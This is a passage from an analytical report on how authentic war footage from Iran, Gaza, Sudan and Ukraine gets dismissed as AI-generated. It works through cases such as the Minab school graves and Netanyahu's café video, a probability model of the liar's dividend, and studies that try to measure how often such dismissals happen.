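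Satellite evidence, which Iranian officials did not control, confirmed that the photograph showed the right place and that the digging happened when Araghchi said it did. A Reuters investigation, published by The Business Standard as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, analysed how the ground in and around Minab changed between 28 February and 2 March. It found major disturbance at the bombed compound and at the cemetery, where diggers had cut rows of rectangular holes.

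The match did not establish how many children were buried there. Eikdar accepted that the burial pictures did not look AI-generated, but saw far fewer than a hundred graves in them. El Ciudadano reports that the BBC found at least 100 graves, some dug and some only marked, in aerial images taken three days after the strike. Eikdar and the BBC may have used different pictures or different definitions of a grave. In either case, the photograph is real, but a reader can still doubt Araghchi's caption.

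According to EBU's *AI on the frontlines*, users also accused the Spanish broadcaster RTVE and other outlets of publishing a fake photograph of the destruction. Grok attributed the picture to a 2021 attack in Kabul, repeated the mistake for hours, and called the news reports a hoax. Other users doubted that so many children would have been at school on a Saturday, which is a normal school day in Iran.

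Iranian officials had given people some reason for suspicion. The Iranian embassy in Austria posted a picture of a blood-spattered schoolbag, and Google's SynthID tool, which looks for a hidden watermark, confirmed that Google's AI had made it. According to Eikdar, Fars and Tasnim, two news agencies close to the Revolutionary Guards, also illustrated their first reports with AI-generated images. Anyone who knew the schoolbag picture was fake had good reason to check the images of the graves, but the opposition accounts called them fake without checking.

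### Evidence of who hit the school

While the argument about the graves continued, evidence grew that American forces had carried out the strike. On 4 March, Michigan Public's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) described NPR's conclusion, based on commercial satellite images, that the school was probably hit during a precision strike on the neighbouring compound, perhaps because of outdated targeting information. Human Rights Watch (2026) counted at least eight impact sites in an image from the same day.

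On 8 March an Iranian agency published a video of a missile hitting a building in the compound. Reuters showed it to five munitions experts. Four thought the missile was probably a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, and the fifth thought it was a glide bomb. One of the experts said that neither Israel nor Iran had a similar weapon. Trump suggested on 9 March that Iran might have Tomahawks, but no American official has offered evidence for this.

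The same day, the *Tehran Times* published photographs of missile fragments. Hany Farid examined the photographs for Reuters and found no sign of manipulation or AI generation. Two of the fragments matched known Tomahawk parts. However, Reuters could not confirm that the fragments were found at the school, and analyzing the pixels could not have established that.

By then Trump was already blaming AI for reports of damage elsewhere. *What's real anymore?* (Chopra, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that buildings and ships shown on fire were not burning, and that the pictures were "FAKE NEWS, generated by AI". Some of the imagery was fake, including an AI-generated video of Dubai's Burj Khalifa collapsing that drew more than 12 million views. But DW notes that Iran had also damaged an American base, as verified satellite images showed. Because Trump didn't name a specific picture, his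 supporters could apply his statement to any they disliked.

*Trump Shrugs Off Minab Strike That Killed Over 100 Children* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in July Trump again blamed AI, this time to dismiss photographic evidence that American forces were responsible for the Minab strike. Of the cases in this section, this one best fits the liar's dividend, because Trump commanded the accused forces and stood to gain from the doubt. Outsiders cannot show that he knew the evidence was real, but Reuters had reported four months earlier that the Pentagon's own investigators thought American forces were probably responsible. The case against them did not depend on any one photograph, so proving one fake would have done little to weaken it.

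The US government has not publicly settled the question. At the start of July, South China Morning Post's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren 4 months ago* (2026) reported that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released the Pentagon's findings. Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026) reported that members of Congress demanded the findings two weeks later. IBTimes UK says the unreleased review blamed outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on an AI system. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon intended to withhold the review until after the November elections.

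### Netanyahu's fingers

The rumour that Benjamin Netanyahu had died began before people examined his fingers for signs of AI. *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026) traces it to 9 March, when people claimed without evidence that Iranian missiles had killed his brother. Over the next few days, they noticed that American envoys had cancelled a visit to Israel and that Netanyahu had missed a military meeting. On 11 March, somebody posted a video showing a man who looked like Netanyahu lying on rubble. The video was probably AI-generated, since two rescue workers seemed to merge and another vanished.

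In a blurry freeze-frame from Netanyahu's first press briefing of the war, on 12 March, his right hand seemed to have six fingers. One post on X with nearly five million views said that AI produces six fingers and humans usually don't, and asked whether Netanyahu was "no more". The apparent sixth finger was the bulge of his palm below the little finger, as PolitiFact explained the next day. The Online Citizen's *Netizens cry deepfake as Netanyahu posts videos* (2026) cites a *Newsweek* review of the longer broadcast that also found five fingers. Extra fingers were also an outdated sign of AI, because the best generators had largely stopped drawing them by 2026.

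Grok nevertheless told users on 13 March that the hand was a "classic AI artifact" (Chowdhury, 2026, *Is The Israeli PM Alive?*). Viewers of another speech found it suspicious that Netanyahu's shirt cuffs kept appearing and disappearing. *Exposed Shirt Cuff Does NOT Prove Netanyahu Video Is AI Generated* (Thompson, 2026) explains that a jacket sleeve rides up when a man stretches out his arm.

Netanyahu tried to end the rumour on 15 March with a video from the Sataf café in Jerusalem. He ordered coffee, joked about his death and held up both hands. Viewers objected that the cup stayed full after a large sip, that his pocket seemed to jump, and that a screen on the counter showed the year 2024. They also shared a result from one detector that labelled the video "96.9 percent AI-generated", though other detectors classified it as real.

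The café posted its own pictures of the visit the same day. Tuquero compared Netanyahu's video with one that a design studio had published in September 2025, and found the same beams and shelves in both. Farid's company, GetReal, found no sign of AI in the picture or the sound. Two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results, but established that the date on the screen was in 2026.

Chowdhury sent the video to WITNESS, which passed it to three independent teams of experts. The teams used tools that look for face swaps, mismatched lips, inconsistent pixels and unnatural movement, and none found significant evidence of manipulation. Some tools flagged the area around the coffee cup, which the experts attributed to the sharp contrast between the cup and Netanyahu's jacket. They thought the blurred background probably came from a phone's portrait mode.

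On 16 March Netanyahu posted a video of himself talking to people outdoors. Viewers noticed that his ring vanished in some frames, and a Community Note on X labelled the footage fake. On 17 March he appeared with the American ambassador, Mike Huckabee, and showed his hands again. Some viewers then compared his ears with older photographs.

### Why more videos did not help

Netanyahu kept answering the argument about his fingers, but many viewers already believed he was dead. Tal Hagin, an information warfare analyst, told Chowdhury that people who began with a conclusion moved to the next piece of supposed evidence when the last one failed. Seeing five fingers could not persuade them, because a good deepfake would also have five.

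Each new video also gave doubters more material. Suppose, for illustration, that compression spoils one frame in 600. At 30 frames a second, each minute of video has 1,800 frames, so viewers who search them all will find about three oddities. Defenders have to explain every one, because a single unexplained oddity is enough to keep the theory going. People examine images closely without understanding how cameras, compression or AI models work, which Sam Gregory, who directs WITNESS, calls "poorly grounded forensic scepticism".

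All the videos also came from the people the doubters accused of a cover-up. Early in the war, Netanyahu's official account had posted a clip in which he seemed to address Iranians in Farsi, a language he doesn't speak. The picture was real, but RTVE's fact-checkers found that the voice was AI-generated. After that, a viewer could reasonably want evidence from someone outside his office. The café's photographs and the older footage of its interior were therefore more useful than another video of his hands.

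Chowdhury's claim that the internet "had already made up its mind" goes further than the evidence. A monitoring tool found the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" 218,580 times on six platforms between 9 and 17 March, but the count doesn't distinguish believers from people who were joking or correcting the rumour. The loudest doubters were not persuaded, but it is unknown how many quieter viewers were.

### Imitation forensics

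The detector score for the café video was a real result, though wrong, but some people during the same war fabricated forensic evidence. Forensic programs often mark the suspicious areas of a picture in bright colours, producing what is called a heatmap. In March 2026, *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) discussed a purported heatmap analysis of a photograph taken in Iran. Chopra reports, citing researchers, that fabricated heatmaps and satellite images were common on social media and that people used them to cast doubt on genuine evidence.

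A fake heatmap is persuasive because most viewers don't know what a real one looks like, and because it makes an accusation seem like a measurement. Readers can test a heatmap by asking which program produced it and running the same file through that program again. DW did this in 2023 and could not reproduce the "AI or Not" result that Jackson Hinkle had posted. Even a genuine heatmap needs interpretation, since ordinary contrast can set off a detection tool, as it did around Netanyahu's cup.

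Fake satellite images can indirectly make people doubt real damage. DW examined fake before-and-after pictures of an American base that Iran had hit. Buildings changed shape between the pictures, and the debris formed repetitive patterns. The fakes looked similar to verified images of the real damage, so a reader who heard only that "the satellite pictures" were fake might conclude that the base was unharmed.

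People who sympathise with the subjects of a photograph can also make it look fake. *The Real Iranian Women Protesters Trump Made Look Synthetic* (Alimardani, April 2026) describes how people used AI to enhance pictures of imprisoned protesters until the women looked artificial, and showed these pictures beside entirely AI-generated portraits. The women were real and faced possible death sentences. This case concerns protest rather than war, but the same enhancement could make a real photograph of a bombing look fake.

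### Accusers, targets and the speed of correction

| Evidence | Who called it fake | Who released it | When the first check or corroboration appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat strike video, 2 September 2025 | Venezuela's communications minister | The US government | The same day, but provisional |
| Photograph of the Minab graves, 2 March 2026 | Iranian opposition accounts; in India, a BJP supporter | Iran's foreign minister | Within three days |
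| Netanyahu's press briefing, 12 March 2026 | Social media users and Grok | The Israeli government | The next day |
| Netanyahu's café video, 15 March 2026 | Social media users and Grok | Netanyahu | The same day |
| Photographic evidence of US responsibility for Minab | Donald Trump, in July 2026 | Several sources, including Iranian media | In March, four months before he dismissed it |

These corrections took much less time than the four weeks DW needed for the photograph of the burned infant in 2023, but their speed did not prevent the dismissals. Jha repeated his claim about Indonesia after Reuters had published the graves photograph with its date and place, and Trump spoke long after Farid had examined the missile fragments. A faster check would not have changed Trump's statement, and it probably would have had little effect on the people who were studying Netanyahu's ears.

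The accusers had different motives. Ñáñez was attacking a foreign enemy, even though the dead came from his own country. The Iranian opposition accounts were attacking their own government. Jha was attacking a rival Indian party in an argument that had little to do with Minab. Many people who doubted Netanyahu's videos had no obvious motive beyond believing the rumour.

The targets also differed in how they could respond. The American and Israeli governments presumably held the original files of their videos and could have given them to independent experts. Netanyahu could film himself again at a café. The parents in Minab had no such options, and the most useful evidence for them came from satellites and journalists.

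## Why do convincing fakes make real footage easier to deny?

Viewers can rarely check a realistic war clip when they see it, so they have to judge it by how it looks and by what they think of the people who posted it. As fakes improve, a clip's appearance becomes less useful as evidence of whether it is real.

### The chance that a realistic clip is real

Let p be the share of comparable clips that the viewer thinks are fabricated, and let q be the chance that a fabrication looks as good as this one. Assume for now that every real clip looks realistic. The chance that a realistic clip is real is then the share of real clips divided by the share of all clips, real or fabricated, that look realistic:

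(1 − p) / ((1 − p) + pq)

Suppose a viewer thinks that 200 of every 1,000 comparable clips are fake (p = 0.2). If one fake in 20 looks realistic (q = 0.05), there are 10 realistic fakes and 800 real clips, so a realistic clip has a 99 per cent chance of being real. If nine in ten fakes look realistic (q = 0.9), there are 180 realistic fakes, and the chance falls to 82 per cent. If the viewer instead thinks that 600 of the 1,000 clips are fake, the same improvement in the fakes lowers the chance from 93 per cent to 43 per cent.

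| Share of comparable clips the viewer thinks are fabricated (p) | Chance that a realistic clip is real if few fakes look good (q = 0.05) | The same chance if most fakes look good (q = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99% | 82% |
| 60% | 93% | 43% |
| 80% | 83% | 22% |
| 99% | 17% | 1% |

So the same technology creates much more doubt in people who already distrust the source. Raising q from 0.05 to 0.9 divides every viewer's odds that the clip is real by 18. The trusting viewer goes from 80 to 1 to about 4 to 1 and still believes the clip, but the viewer with p at 0.6 starts at about 13 to 1 and ends up thinking it is probably fake. The effect is greatest for people who think that roughly four clips in five are fabricated, and it is smaller for those who believe almost nothing, because they have little belief left to lose.

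If every fake looked perfect, q would be 1 and the formula would reduce to 1 − p, leaving the viewer with whatever they thought of the source before watching. Better fakes can't push belief below that level if all real clips look realistic, but real war footage is often dark, shaky and compressed. Suppose only 70 per cent of real clips look realistic, compared with 90 per cent of fakes. A realistic-looking clip is then mild evidence of fabrication, and the viewer with p at 0.6 should give it a 34 per cent chance of being real, down from 40 per cent before seeing it. The Iranian opposition accounts that rejected pictures because "the lighting is too good" were arguing in this way, but without knowing either percentage.

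In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D derive a more general formula for election recordings. It accounts for a detector that screens the recordings and for signed records of origin, whose spread makes unsigned recordings less credible. If no recordings are signed and the detector never flags a real one, the formula reduces to the one above, with q as the share of fakes that the detector misses. In one of their examples, 30 per cent of the recordings in circulation are synthetic and the detector wrongly flags 5 per cent of real ones. A recording that passes has an 88 per cent chance of being real if the detector catches 70 per cent of fakes, and a 96 per cent chance if it catches 90 per cent.

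Darapaneni and colleagues call the remaining doubt the liar's dividend. It is the doubt a liar could exploit in principle, because the formula gives what a careful viewer should believe, and real viewers may believe something else. Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge this and cite evidence that voters mostly don't update their beliefs this way.

The least certain number in the calculation is p, partly because it depends on what the viewer counts as comparable. Someone looking at the photograph of the graves in Minab could compare it with everything on X about the war, everything Iranian officials have posted, or pictures that match satellite images. Each comparison gives a different p, and the viewer can't work out from the formula which one to use.

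### Denials that carry no information

An official shown ordering an attack may say that AI made the video. That denial is evidence of a fake only to the extent that the official is more likely to deny a fake video than a real one. If the official would deny the video either way, a viewer who thought it had an 82 per cent chance of being real should still think so. If the viewer thinks officials admit that half of all real videos are real and always deny fake ones, the denial halves the odds that the video is real and lowers the chance to 69 per cent.

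People accused of war crimes rarely confess, so their denials are almost no evidence that a video is fake. A denial can still persuade viewers who don't consider that the official would probably have denied a real video too. It can also suggest AI to someone who hadn't thought of it. When the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol said of his leaked recording that software could now imitate anyone's voice, he was making an argument about how easily a voice can be faked, which readers could assess without trusting him.

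A denial may be worth making even if it persuades nobody new, because some listeners only want a reason to go on supporting the accused. Darapaneni and colleagues suggest that fakes may do harm mainly by leaving voters "licensed to disbelieve the genuine", rather than by deceiving them. The accused also has a reason not to stay silent, since innocent people deny fake recordings and silence would seem like an admission of guilt.

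Most commenters who replied to Ardol rejected his excuse. One wrote, in Mohamed's translation, "Your true nature has been known for a long time", and added that the recording was not the only reason. That commenter had made up their mind about Ardol before hearing the recording, so his denial was unlikely to change it.

### Motivated reasoning and truth-default theory

The formula describes a viewer who weighs probabilities, which few people do while scrolling through a feed. Psychologists and communication researchers have offered other accounts.

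Truth-default theory, developed by the American communication researcher Timothy Levine, holds that people normally believe what others tell them without considering whether it might be false. Levine thinks this is usually sensible because most people are honest most of the time. People become suspicious when something prompts them to, such as an obvious motive to lie, a story that contradicts itself or known facts, or a warning from someone else. The theory is about what people tell one another, so applying it to war footage extends it beyond its original subject. But it suggests why even a baseless accusation that a clip is AI-generated can have an effect, since it can prompt viewers who had believed the clip without question to wonder whether it is real.

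People engaged in motivated reasoning accept footage easily when it supports what they want to be true and look for flaws when it contradicts that. Mohamed extends this to corrections, since people may call a fact-checker biased when the verdict goes against their side. In Sudan, though, people also have long experience of partisan media, which alone could make them distrust a fact-checker.

People may also just not think hard enough. Mohamed cites research in which those who did badly on a test of reflective thinking believed more fake news, whatever their politics. But more thinking would not necessarily have helped some of the Sudanese commenters, who put real effort into fitting a recording to what they already believed.

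If truth-default theory is right, warnings and odd details should make people doubt footage whichever side it helps. The American who took Saeed Ismail for an AI creation because of the lettering on his blanket did not support the war in Gaza, so his mistake fits this theory better than motivated reasoning. If motivated reasoning is the cause, people should mostly reject what their opponents post, as the Iranian opposition accounts did with the graves at Minab. Experimenters have measured this partisan bias, but individual cases are often ambiguous. On 7 April 2026 Eyal Yakoby, a pro-Israel activist in the United States, reposted authentic footage of Iranian casualties. Alimardani quotes a reply whose writer said that AI, staging and manipulated headlines had "made me question everything", and then objected to American taxpayers funding any involvement in the Middle East. The writer may have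 stopped believing footage by default, or may have found this footage inconvenient.

Both accounts can also be true of the same person. An odd detail or an accusation starts the doubt, and the amount of evidence needed to end it depends on what the viewer wants to believe.

Some people distrust footage for reasons unrelated to what they want to be true. Iranians whose government had lied to them for decades had good reason to suspect that a photograph was fake, whatever they hoped. A partisan can reject the same photograph and give the same reason. One way to tell them apart is to see how each treats footage they would like to believe from an equally unreliable source, since a person with honest grounds for distrust should doubt that footage too.

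### The patient with a third leg

People can also raise doubts about a real photograph by altering it and then pointing out the alteration. On 1 April 2024, after Israeli troops withdrew from Al-Shifa hospital in Gaza City, the photographer Mahmoud Shalha took a picture there of two wounded young men. An unknown person edited the picture to give one of them a third leg. Accounts that supported Israel shared the altered picture with captions such as "A man with three legs is a divine miracle!", according to *As part of the “Pallywood” campaign… Israeli accounts share the image*, by the Palestinian fact-checking group Tahaqaq. The group reached Shalha by the next day and also found the same wounded man in an Al Jazeera video from the hospital.

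Shah (2024), writing for the fact-checking site Logically Facts, compared the viral picture with the Al Jazeera video, in which the man has two legs. Some posts had claimed that Hamas generated the whole image with AI. Alimardani and Rigot say the forger used AI to add the extra leg, while Shah refers to digital editing tools and says AI did not generate the picture. Both accounts could be right if the forger used an AI editing tool on a real photograph.

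Adding a leg was effective because extra limbs were a well-known fault of image generators. The forger had planted supposed proof of fakery that anyone could spot without special knowledge. Most of the altered picture was still Shalha's photograph, so anyone who later saw the original could easily recognise it as "the one with three legs" and dismiss it too. Alimardani and Rigot report that the altered version kept circulating after the investigator Tal Hagin had traced the original.

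### The streets of Tehran

A fake can do similar damage even if no part of it comes from a real photograph. In January 2026, Iranian security forces killed thousands of protesters. On 9 April, Yakoby posted what looked like a photo of the aftermath, showing people cleaning blood off a Tehran street. Within hours, Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify said it was AI-generated, pointing to meaningless Persian shop signs and errors in the bodies. Yakoby then deleted it. Full Fact's *Fake image of people cleaning blood off street in Iran shared* reports that users shared the image thousands of times across X, Instagram and Threads. The forensics expert Siwei Lyu told Full Fact that a broom merged into a hose and that the perspective lines didn't meet where they should.

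The scene resembled something that had really happened. A woman in Tehran told Alimardani and Rigot that she had watched crews wash protesters' blood from the streets of her neighbourhood. She took no pictures because there were too many security forces around. People in Shiraz sent out photographs of blood, but these showed only the ground because raising a phone higher might have given the photographer away. Guards at checkpoints searched phones and detained people who had protest footage. The fake was therefore more dramatic and complete than most of the real evidence.

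Alimardani and Rigot argue that the exposed fake gave the Iranian government what it needed to cast doubt on all records of the killings, though they quote no official using this image that way. In two other cases, government supporters or officials did use a fake to cast doubt on real evidence. France 24's *How AI-generated images are being used to deny the massacre* (2026) describes an AI-generated picture of hundreds of bodies in a Tehran morgue. Supporters of the government used it to attack a real photograph from the same morgue. France 24 confirmed the scene in the real photograph with several videos, some filmed in the same courtyard. Alimardani also reports that the opposition channel Iran International shared an AI-generated video of political prisoners on their way to a Revolutionary Guards base. Iran's judiciary correctly called it a fabrication, then used it to dismiss evidence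 from the prisons in general.

In the formula, an exposed fake raises p. A viewer who had thought that 20 per cent of the pictures from the crackdown were fabricated might now think that 60 per cent were. At q = 0.9, that change lowers the chance that a realistic picture is real from 82 to 43 per cent. This is reasonable for other pictures from whoever posted the fake. But it makes little sense to treat every picture of the killings as if it had the same source, and the photographs from Shiraz came from different people by a different route.

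Fake and authentic images sometimes come from the same source. DW found AI-generated pictures of the January crackdown credited to SalamPix and the French photo agency ABACA, including one of a gunman whose feet differed in size and shape. ABACA also distributed authentic photographs of a strike on Tehran on 1 March, which people soon called fake. Anyone who knew about the earlier pictures had some reason to look more carefully at the agency's later ones.

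### Sharpened copies of real photographs

People who alter real images with AI often don't mean to discredit them. In March 2026 a high-resolution picture of an American pilot kneeling before a Kuwaiti man spread widely, and some news outlets published it. The pilot seemed to have four fingers on each hand. *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of Mideast war* (Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick, 2026) reports that AFP's fact-checkers found Google's invisible AI watermark in the file, then found an earlier, blurry copy on Telegram that otherwise matched it exactly. AI detection tools classified the earlier copy as real, a video showed the same scene, and satellite images confirmed the location. Someone had apparently used AI to sharpen a real photograph, and the software had invented the missing detail.

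When a detector correctly flags an AI-retouched copy of an authentic picture, viewers are wrong to conclude that the event never happened. This mistake is likely to become more common because, as Alimardani notes, ordinary photo-editing programs now include AI retouching, so more authentic pictures carry some trace of AI.

Some AI-enhanced copies of real images misrepresent the event. Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick compared a photograph of a fire near Erbil airport in Iraq with an AI-enhanced version, in which the fire and smoke were far larger. In January, an enhanced frame from a video of federal agents shooting Alex Pretti in Minneapolis led some viewers to mistake the phone in his hand for a weapon. Viewers who rejected the altered details were right, but the fire and the shooting were real. Evangelos Kanoulas, an AI professor in Amsterdam, gave AFP his opinion that such pictures make people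 doubt authentic ones too.

### The cost of accusing and the cost of answering

Anyone can call a picture AI-generated in a few seconds, but answering the accusation can take much more work. Erfan Kouchari took photographs of the strike on Tehran in Niloofar Square for a news outlet linked to the Iranian state, and *The Guardian* and *The Telegraph* published some of them. A user on X who claimed to be a visual effects artist posted "heatmaps" of the pictures and verdicts from Gemini and ChatGPT. Kouchari then published his originals beside the edited versions. He wrote that he knew even the raw photographs would not persuade his accusers, and later deleted the post, which had received 615 likes.

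anlen and Alimardani asked two specialists to examine the heatmaps. One said that they didn't mark any meaningful flaws, and the other thought that AI had made the heatmaps themselves. anlen and Alimardani also found that a second photographer, Hamid Vakili, had recorded the same scene seconds later from another position. This is strong evidence, although both men worked for the same picture service, so a determined doubter could reject them together.

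A week later, an account calling itself the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute attacked a *New York Times* photograph of a crowd in Tehran. It used error level analysis, which re-saves a picture and marks the areas that compression changes most. The journalist Craig Silverman discovered that the account had analysed a screenshot of an Instagram post, including the buttons around the photograph. The result was worthless because a screenshot has compression marks of its own. Readers can see this error only if they know how the method works, but a striking image was enough to make the accusation. The thread drew more than 600,000 views. According to anlen and Alimardani, it reached far more people than any correction, but they give no figure for the corrections.

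If an accusation takes one minute to write and four hours to answer, one person posting for an hour could create 240 hours of work, provided each accusation concerned a different picture. In practice, many people make accusations about the same picture, and one good check answers them all. But one check is no longer enough if the accusers keep changing their argument, as they did with Netanyahu's hand, coffee cup and ring.

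Sudanese fact-checkers also struggle to get corrections to people, Mohamed reports, partly because rumours spread through households by word of mouth while corrections appear only online. Most viewers will not look for a correction. Mohamed draws on an older theory that people remain uncertain when information is too hard to obtain, and deepfakes make it harder. A viewer with no decision to make about a distant war has little reason to spend an hour checking one photograph.

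Delay also helps the accuser. Alimardani and Rigot argue that a lie about footage can work even if checking later disproves it, as long as it creates "an interval of doubt" while people are forming their first opinion. The people who appear in the footage or recorded it often have to dispel that doubt themselves. Ismail spent hours proving that he existed. Answering can also endanger witnesses under a hostile government, because the best proof is often the original file and an account of where the photographer stood. The people who photographed the pavements of Shiraz could not offer that publicly without identifying themselves to the security forces.

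## How often is real war footage dismissed as AI-generated?

The cases from Ukraine, Sudan, Gaza and Iran became known because somebody disputed the footage and somebody else checked it. They can't show how many other recordings people accepted without dispute, or how many dismissals nobody investigated. Alimardani and Rigot's work has the same limit, since it describes cases and gives no rates.

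To measure this properly, researchers would start with a large set of war recordings known to be authentic, chosen without regard to whether anyone had challenged them. They would then find out what share had been called AI-generated, how many viewers saw the accusation, and how many of those viewers stopped believing the recording because of it.

How often real war footage is dismissed as AI-generated depends heavily on what researchers measure, and the same data can support several accurate figures. Suppose researchers follow 1,000 authentic clips with 10 million views between them. People call 20 of the clips AI-generated, which is 2 per cent. Because people argue mostly about popular clips, these 20 account for 4 million views, or 40 per cent. The accusation appears alongside the clip in 1 million views (10 per cent of all views) and changes the viewer's mind in 100,000 of them (1 per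 cent of all views).

Nobody seems to have measured how often real footage from any war is dismissed as AI-generated. Existing studies mostly begin with material that people had already disputed, so they lack the total number of authentic recordings needed to calculate a rate.

### Tweets about deepfakes in 2022

Twomey and colleagues were the first to study how people discussed deepfakes during a war. They collected 4,869 tweets, excluding retweets, that were posted from 1 January to 1 August 2022 and contained "deepfake" together with "Zelensky", "Ukraine" or "Putin". They discarded 1,984 that only passed on news stories, 691 in languages they weren't studying, 590 duplicates, 212 that were little more than links to pictures or videos, and 161 with too little text to interpret. Of the remaining 1,231, most were in English and the rest in German or French.

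Twomey and colleagues labelled the function of each tweet and grouped the labels into themes. One researcher did most of this work, including deciding whether a video called a deepfake really was one. In 60 tweets, people called real media fake, and in 11 they correctly identified a deepfake. In another 25, they pointed out signs that a video was not a deepfake. Almost no tweets came from people who had believed a deepfake was real. The researchers concluded that much of the misinformation in their collection consisted of claims that real media were deepfakes.

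That is true of the collection, but the search terms made it likely. People who wrongly accuse a real video of being a deepfake will often use that word. The search would miss people who believe a deepfake, as Twomey and colleagues acknowledge, because they have no reason to use it. The ratio of 60 to 11 therefore doesn't show whether people reject real videos more often than they fall for fakes.

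The 60 tweets are about 5 per cent of those analysed, but that is not a rate for war footage, because many of them concerned a single video in which Putin's hand seemed to pass through a microphone. People misidentified actual war footage in only two instances. The researchers deliberately avoided sensitive combat footage, so they make no claim about how common such mistakes were. Another 85 tweets expressed distrust of footage from the war, and 21 called the entire war a deepfake, which is hard to count as dismissing any particular recording.

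Twomey and colleagues left out tweets in Russian and Ukrainian. Their reasons included respect for the people living through the war, the risk of exposing researchers to distressing footage, their own lack of fluency, and Twitter's small audience in eastern Europe. These are reasonable grounds, but they mean the study describes how western Europeans and North Americans talked about the war, and largely misses Telegram and the Russian social networks. The researchers also excluded retweets, which would have provided a simple measure of how far each accusation spread.

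### One-third of WITNESS's cases

In March 2023, WITNESS launched the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which puts journalists, fact-checkers and civil society groups in touch with forensic experts. About a third of its cases turn out to be authentic media wrongly called AI-generated. This is the nearest thing to a published rate, but WITNESS staff have described the figure in several ways.

Agunwa and Cobbinah (2025) applied the one-third figure to 2024 alone and attributed the false claims to politicians. In March 2026, WITNESS (2026) described the third as cases of the liar's dividend or "plausible deniability", in which people deny that an event occurred. In a comment to Meta's Oversight Board that May, WITNESS (2026) attributed the false labels to "political actors or confused audiences". The last description is the most useful because it includes sincere mistakes, but it also means that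 the figure does not measure how often people were lying. The comment refers to cases submitted for analysis, whereas WITNESS's announcement of the comment refers to cases analysed. These totals differ because, as *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025) reports, some of the experts declined files whose quality was too poor for a reliable result.

Many of the Force's cases have nothing to do with war. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) reports that the Force received footage of Israeli strikes on Tehran that year, but also leaked phone calls from Bolivia and Iraq and a supposed news report about a referendum in Ecuador. WITNESS doesn't publish a separate share for war footage.

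Even a caseload made up entirely of war footage could not give a rate for war footage in general. People send the Force an item because they already doubt it or because somebody else has called it fake. The Force also selects from what it receives, and WITNESS's *Expression of interest*, a form for prospective members, says that it takes "some of the most difficult" cases. Two imaginary wars show how little the one-third figure reveals about everything outside the caseload:

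| | War A | War B |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic recordings in circulation | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Authentic recordings that people call AI-generated | 500 (0.5%) | 20,000 (20%) |
| Actual fakes that people suspect | 1,000 | 40,000 |
| Authentic recordings sent to the experts | 50 | 50 |
| Fakes sent to the experts | 100 | 100 |
| Authentic share of the caseload | One-third | One-third |

People dismiss real recordings as AI-generated 40 times as often in War B as in War A. But the experts can handle only 150 cases from each war, and they see the same mix of cases in both.

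The figure is more informative about the experts' own work. A suspicious file that a fact-checker sends them has a substantial chance of being real, so anyone who treats suspicion as strong evidence of fakery will often be wrong.

It is also hard to establish a trend from the caseload. Wojciak and anlen wrote in December 2025 that the mislabelling of authentic content was "rising even faster" than AI manipulation, but gave no figures. If they were right, and people kept choosing cases in the same way, the authentic share of cases should have grown. WITNESS reported that share as a third for 2024 and roughly a third in May 2026. Both numbers are rounded, and the later one may cover all three years of the Force's work, which would hide a recent increase. The figures therefore neither support nor refute the claim.

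### Community Notes

X publishes data on all its Community Notes, including the majority that never appear under a post because too few raters with differing views agreed on them. This data is one of the few large records of what people dispute online.

The American think tank Brookings used these data to study the Iran war of 2026. It found more than 5,000 notes on X that mentioned AI since the war began, the highest level since generative tools became widely available. Such notes rose from about 1.5 per cent of all notes around the American election of 2024 to 7 to 8 per cent in the two months before Brookings published its analysis.

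The writer of a note that mentions AI may be correctly identifying a fake, wrongly calling a real recording fake (as happened with Netanyahu's outdoor video of 16 March), or defending a real recording against that accusation. A mention of AI therefore does not show that anyone used it. Brookings thinks dismissals of true content probably contributed to the rise, but did not sort the notes to count those dismissals.

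The search terms also picked up some notes that had little to do with AI-generated pictures. The terms included "bot" and "bots", which people often use for automated accounts, and the names of several chatbots. They also included "palm", the name of an older Google language model. A note explaining that Netanyahu's sixth finger was really the edge of his palm might therefore count, though that note would be about the right subject. Brookings counted notes written since the war began, so some may not have been about the war.

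For *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) started with 1.8 million notes that X users wrote about misleading posts between January 2021 and January 2026, and kept about 152,000 pairs of notes and posts that concerned an image or a video. They sorted these into miscaptioned, edited and AI-generated media, using keywords in the notes and an AI model that read the note and post and examined the picture.

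Miscaptioned media, which Chrysidis and colleagues define as authentic pictures or videos in a misleading context, made up 60 per cent of the image entries and 76 per cent of the video entries. AI-generated media made up 16 and 13 per cent. The researchers had no category for authentic media falsely called AI-generated. If the writer of a note made that mistake about a real photograph, their method would tend to label it AI-generated, because the note's wording strongly influenced the result. They checked 600 entries by hand and agreed with most of the labels, but they do not describe checking the recordings themselves against independent evidence. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (2025) has the same problem, because it relied on a language model to classify 82,076 posts from their notes.

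The categories in *The Synthetic Media Shift* set a rough upper limit on false accusations by note-writers. If every note behind the "AI-generated" label were wrong, these accusations would make up about 16 per cent of the image entries and 13 per cent of the video entries. The true share must be far lower, because many of the notes clearly identified fakes. But if only one in 20 was wrong, the collection would contain more than 1,000 authentic images and videos recorded as synthetic.

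About 11 per cent of the notes mentioned AI, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of the posts they were attached to. Some notes mentioned it only because they cited Grok or ChatGPT as evidence. The low figure for posts suggests that few explicitly alleged AI fakery. That figure doesn't cover replies, where people commonly make such accusations, unless somebody wrote a note about the reply itself.

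### Fact-checkers rarely count the verdict "real"

Fact-checkers see these accusations every day, and a count of how often they found a picture to be real would be a useful second measure. But their statistics mostly sort false content by type, and a real photograph wrongly called AI-generated doesn't fit any of those categories.

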